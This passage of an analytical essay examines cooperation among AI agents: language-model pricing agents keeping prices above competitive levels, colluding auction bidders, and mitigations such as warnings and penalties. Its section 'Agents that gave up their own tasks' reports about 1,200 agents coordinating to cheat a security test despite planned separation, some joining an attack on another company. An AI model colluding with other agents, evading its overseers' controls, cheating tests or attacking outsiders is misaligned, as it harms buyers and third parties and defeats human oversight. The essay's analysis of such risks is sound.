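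For the two sellers alone, the monopoly price gives the largest total and the best result for the worse-off seller, and each seller could want the other to charge it too. When buyers are also counted, competition gives the largest total, 116 compared with 100. In a laboratory game, the experimenter is the only outsider who pays for the players' cooperation, so researchers can treat more cooperation as better. A standard requiring an AI to cooperate at least as often as people do would be harmful if it applied to rival sellers.

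Auctions raise the same problem. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 bidders compete repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. When the instructions stressed the benefits of winning cheaply, each bidder earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction on average, which would leave the seller with about $7.70 for an item worth $10. When the instructions stressed winning, the seller would get about $9.90.

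Buyers can lose money even when sellers don't coordinate. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which online platforms and the sellers on them separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, and the consumers who rely on those agents lose money.

Ordinary human conduct isn't a clear standard for pricing either. Fish and colleagues describe a 2024 study of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu. Managers with stronger cognitive skills favored keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors more, started more price wars and earned less. Buyers benefit from some managers' poor strategy. If a model sets prices as well as the best managers, and every shop can use it, that benefit could disappear even if sellers care about buyers as much as before.

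### When prices come down

Sellers that differ may find it harder to keep prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient agents sustained high prices, and that differences between agents weakened the effect. Fish and colleagues also paired sellers that had different instructions. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but the seller with profit-focused instructions charged less than it did against one with the same instructions. If every seller uses the same model, buyers lose whatever protection such differences give them.

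Evidence from real markets is consistent with this, though it concerns older software. According to Lu and colleagues, a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found higher margins and less undercutting in markets with only two stations. Lu and colleagues also cite it as evidence that algorithms often keep prices high only when both firms use the same type. Fish and colleagues cite newer research in which firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than others. The software may not have caused this, because firms that already planned to raise prices may have been more likely to adopt it.

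How a firm sets up a model can matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, where the two products are identical and every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. Older learning programs usually end up competing in this market, although some pairs need millions of rounds. Language models that read the full price history and set a new price every round kept prices high. Models that read only a summary and revised their plans every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price when they played each other. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what keeps prices high.

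Researchers disagree about how well it works to simply tell AI agents not to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, this instruction lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of production. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits worked better, and adding a new competitor that priced at random worked best.

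The studies used different models and wording, which could explain the disagreement. But even an instruction that works perfectly helps buyers only if sellers use it, and a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to. Penalties and new competitors don't depend on the seller's willingness to help buyers.

### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Large groups of agents have also cooperated outside simulated markets. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began working together to cheat on a security test during which the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research.

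The group learned much of what it knew from agents that ran experiments for the "collective" at the risk of failing their own tasks. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, calls this peer altruism in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The agents didn't free-ride, and several of the volunteers ended their own runs early.

These agents treated each other better than people usually do in a public goods game, but, as with the sellers, the harm fell on people outside the group. A thousand human strangers would probably have included some who did nothing, some who quarreled and some who reported the plan. This variety makes it harder for people to achieve anything together, but it also protects people outside the group.

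The comparison with human altruism has limits. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete, and recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, so some volunteers gave up very little. Other agents sometimes put heavy pressure on the volunteers. The 1,200 agents were only a fraction of the tens of thousands in the test, so they don't show how a typical agent would behave.

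It is also unclear why the agents helped each other. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the agents agreeable and so easy to persuade, they may have absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human writing, or developers may have rewarded them for a group's success. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and a developer who knew only that the agents were more cooperative than people couldn't tell which remedy to use.

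### How a model can change what people do

People are influenced by what others do, as the dictators were in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment. If a model makes a large share of the choices that people see, its behavior becomes part of the descriptive norm.

A simple calculation shows how a model's gifts could change what people give. Suppose people would give 28% on their own, but they instead give a weighted average of that 28% (three quarters) and the average gift they see (one quarter). Suppose also that a model makes half of the gifts they see. Human gifts then settle at about 31% if the model always gives 50%, and at about 25% if it always gives 10%. These weights are invented, and the real ones could be much smaller or larger.

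A model that copied the human average would leave human gifts at 28%, but it would not be neutral if human norms changed. If people became more generous and would give 40% if left to themselves, a model that still gave 28% would hold them at about 38%. Human norms have changed a great deal over time, often because a few people behaved differently from everyone else. A model that repeats the old average in millions of decisions slows such change, whether for better or worse.

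A developer could keep updating the model to match the latest human average, but the model's earlier choices would have helped produce that average. The more decisions the model makes, the less the average is an independent check on it.

### Judges, regulators and firms

Large human institutions also make decisions that affect very many people. A tax office applies the same rules to millions of people, a bank may use one formula to score every loan applicant, and a supermarket chain can set prices in hundreds of towns. If we accept this from institutions, it may seem unfair to object when a model does it.

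But a tax office has to follow published rules, explain its decisions and hear appeals, because its mistakes affect so many people. Nobody judges it by how generously the average person would treat a taxpayer. The objection shows that scale is not unique to AI, but it also suggests that a widely used model should meet the standards we set for institutions, not those we set for ordinary people.

The rules for judges fit a model that decides between competing claims, such as one that allocates housing. Judges should treat like cases alike, give reasons and step aside if they have an interest in the outcome. A person who loses can usually appeal to a different judge. An appeal from one copy of a model to another is worth much less, because the second copy may repeat the first one's mistake. To avoid this, a person or a substantially different model would have to hear the appeal.

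A developer deciding how a model should divide money in millions of cases is more like a regulator writing a rule than a person giving a gift. Every copy of the model in the same position will tend to act alike, so universalizing a choice, or asking what would happen if everyone made it, is close to forecasting its effects. Regulators often have to publish a draft, hear from the people it would affect and give reasons for the final version. Developers could do the same before changing how a widely used model treats people.

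Unlike a standard based on average human play, the rules for firms depend on a firm's size. In many countries, competition law forbids dominant firms from doing some things that small rivals may do, and banks whose failure would endanger others face stricter capital requirements. Firms also remain responsible for the tools they use. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

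None of these comparisons fits perfectly. A judge's neutrality would be wrong for an agent that owes loyalty to a client, and institutions have often followed unjust rules consistently. Accountability also works differently. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues argue in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* that society gives professionals discretion because they hold licenses and can lose their jobs or be sued, none of which applies to a model. They recommend that Anthropic tie the ethical terms in its published constitution for its model Claude to human rights law.

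Individual users see only their own cases, so the responsibility has to fall on the developer and the firms that use the model. A job applicant who gets five rejections can't tell whether five employers judged her application separately or all relied on the same model. A shopper can't tell whether a high price reflects high costs or two copies of a model avoiding a price war. Someone with access to records from many users has to look for these patterns, and a developer that doesn't share such records should at least be required to look for them itself.
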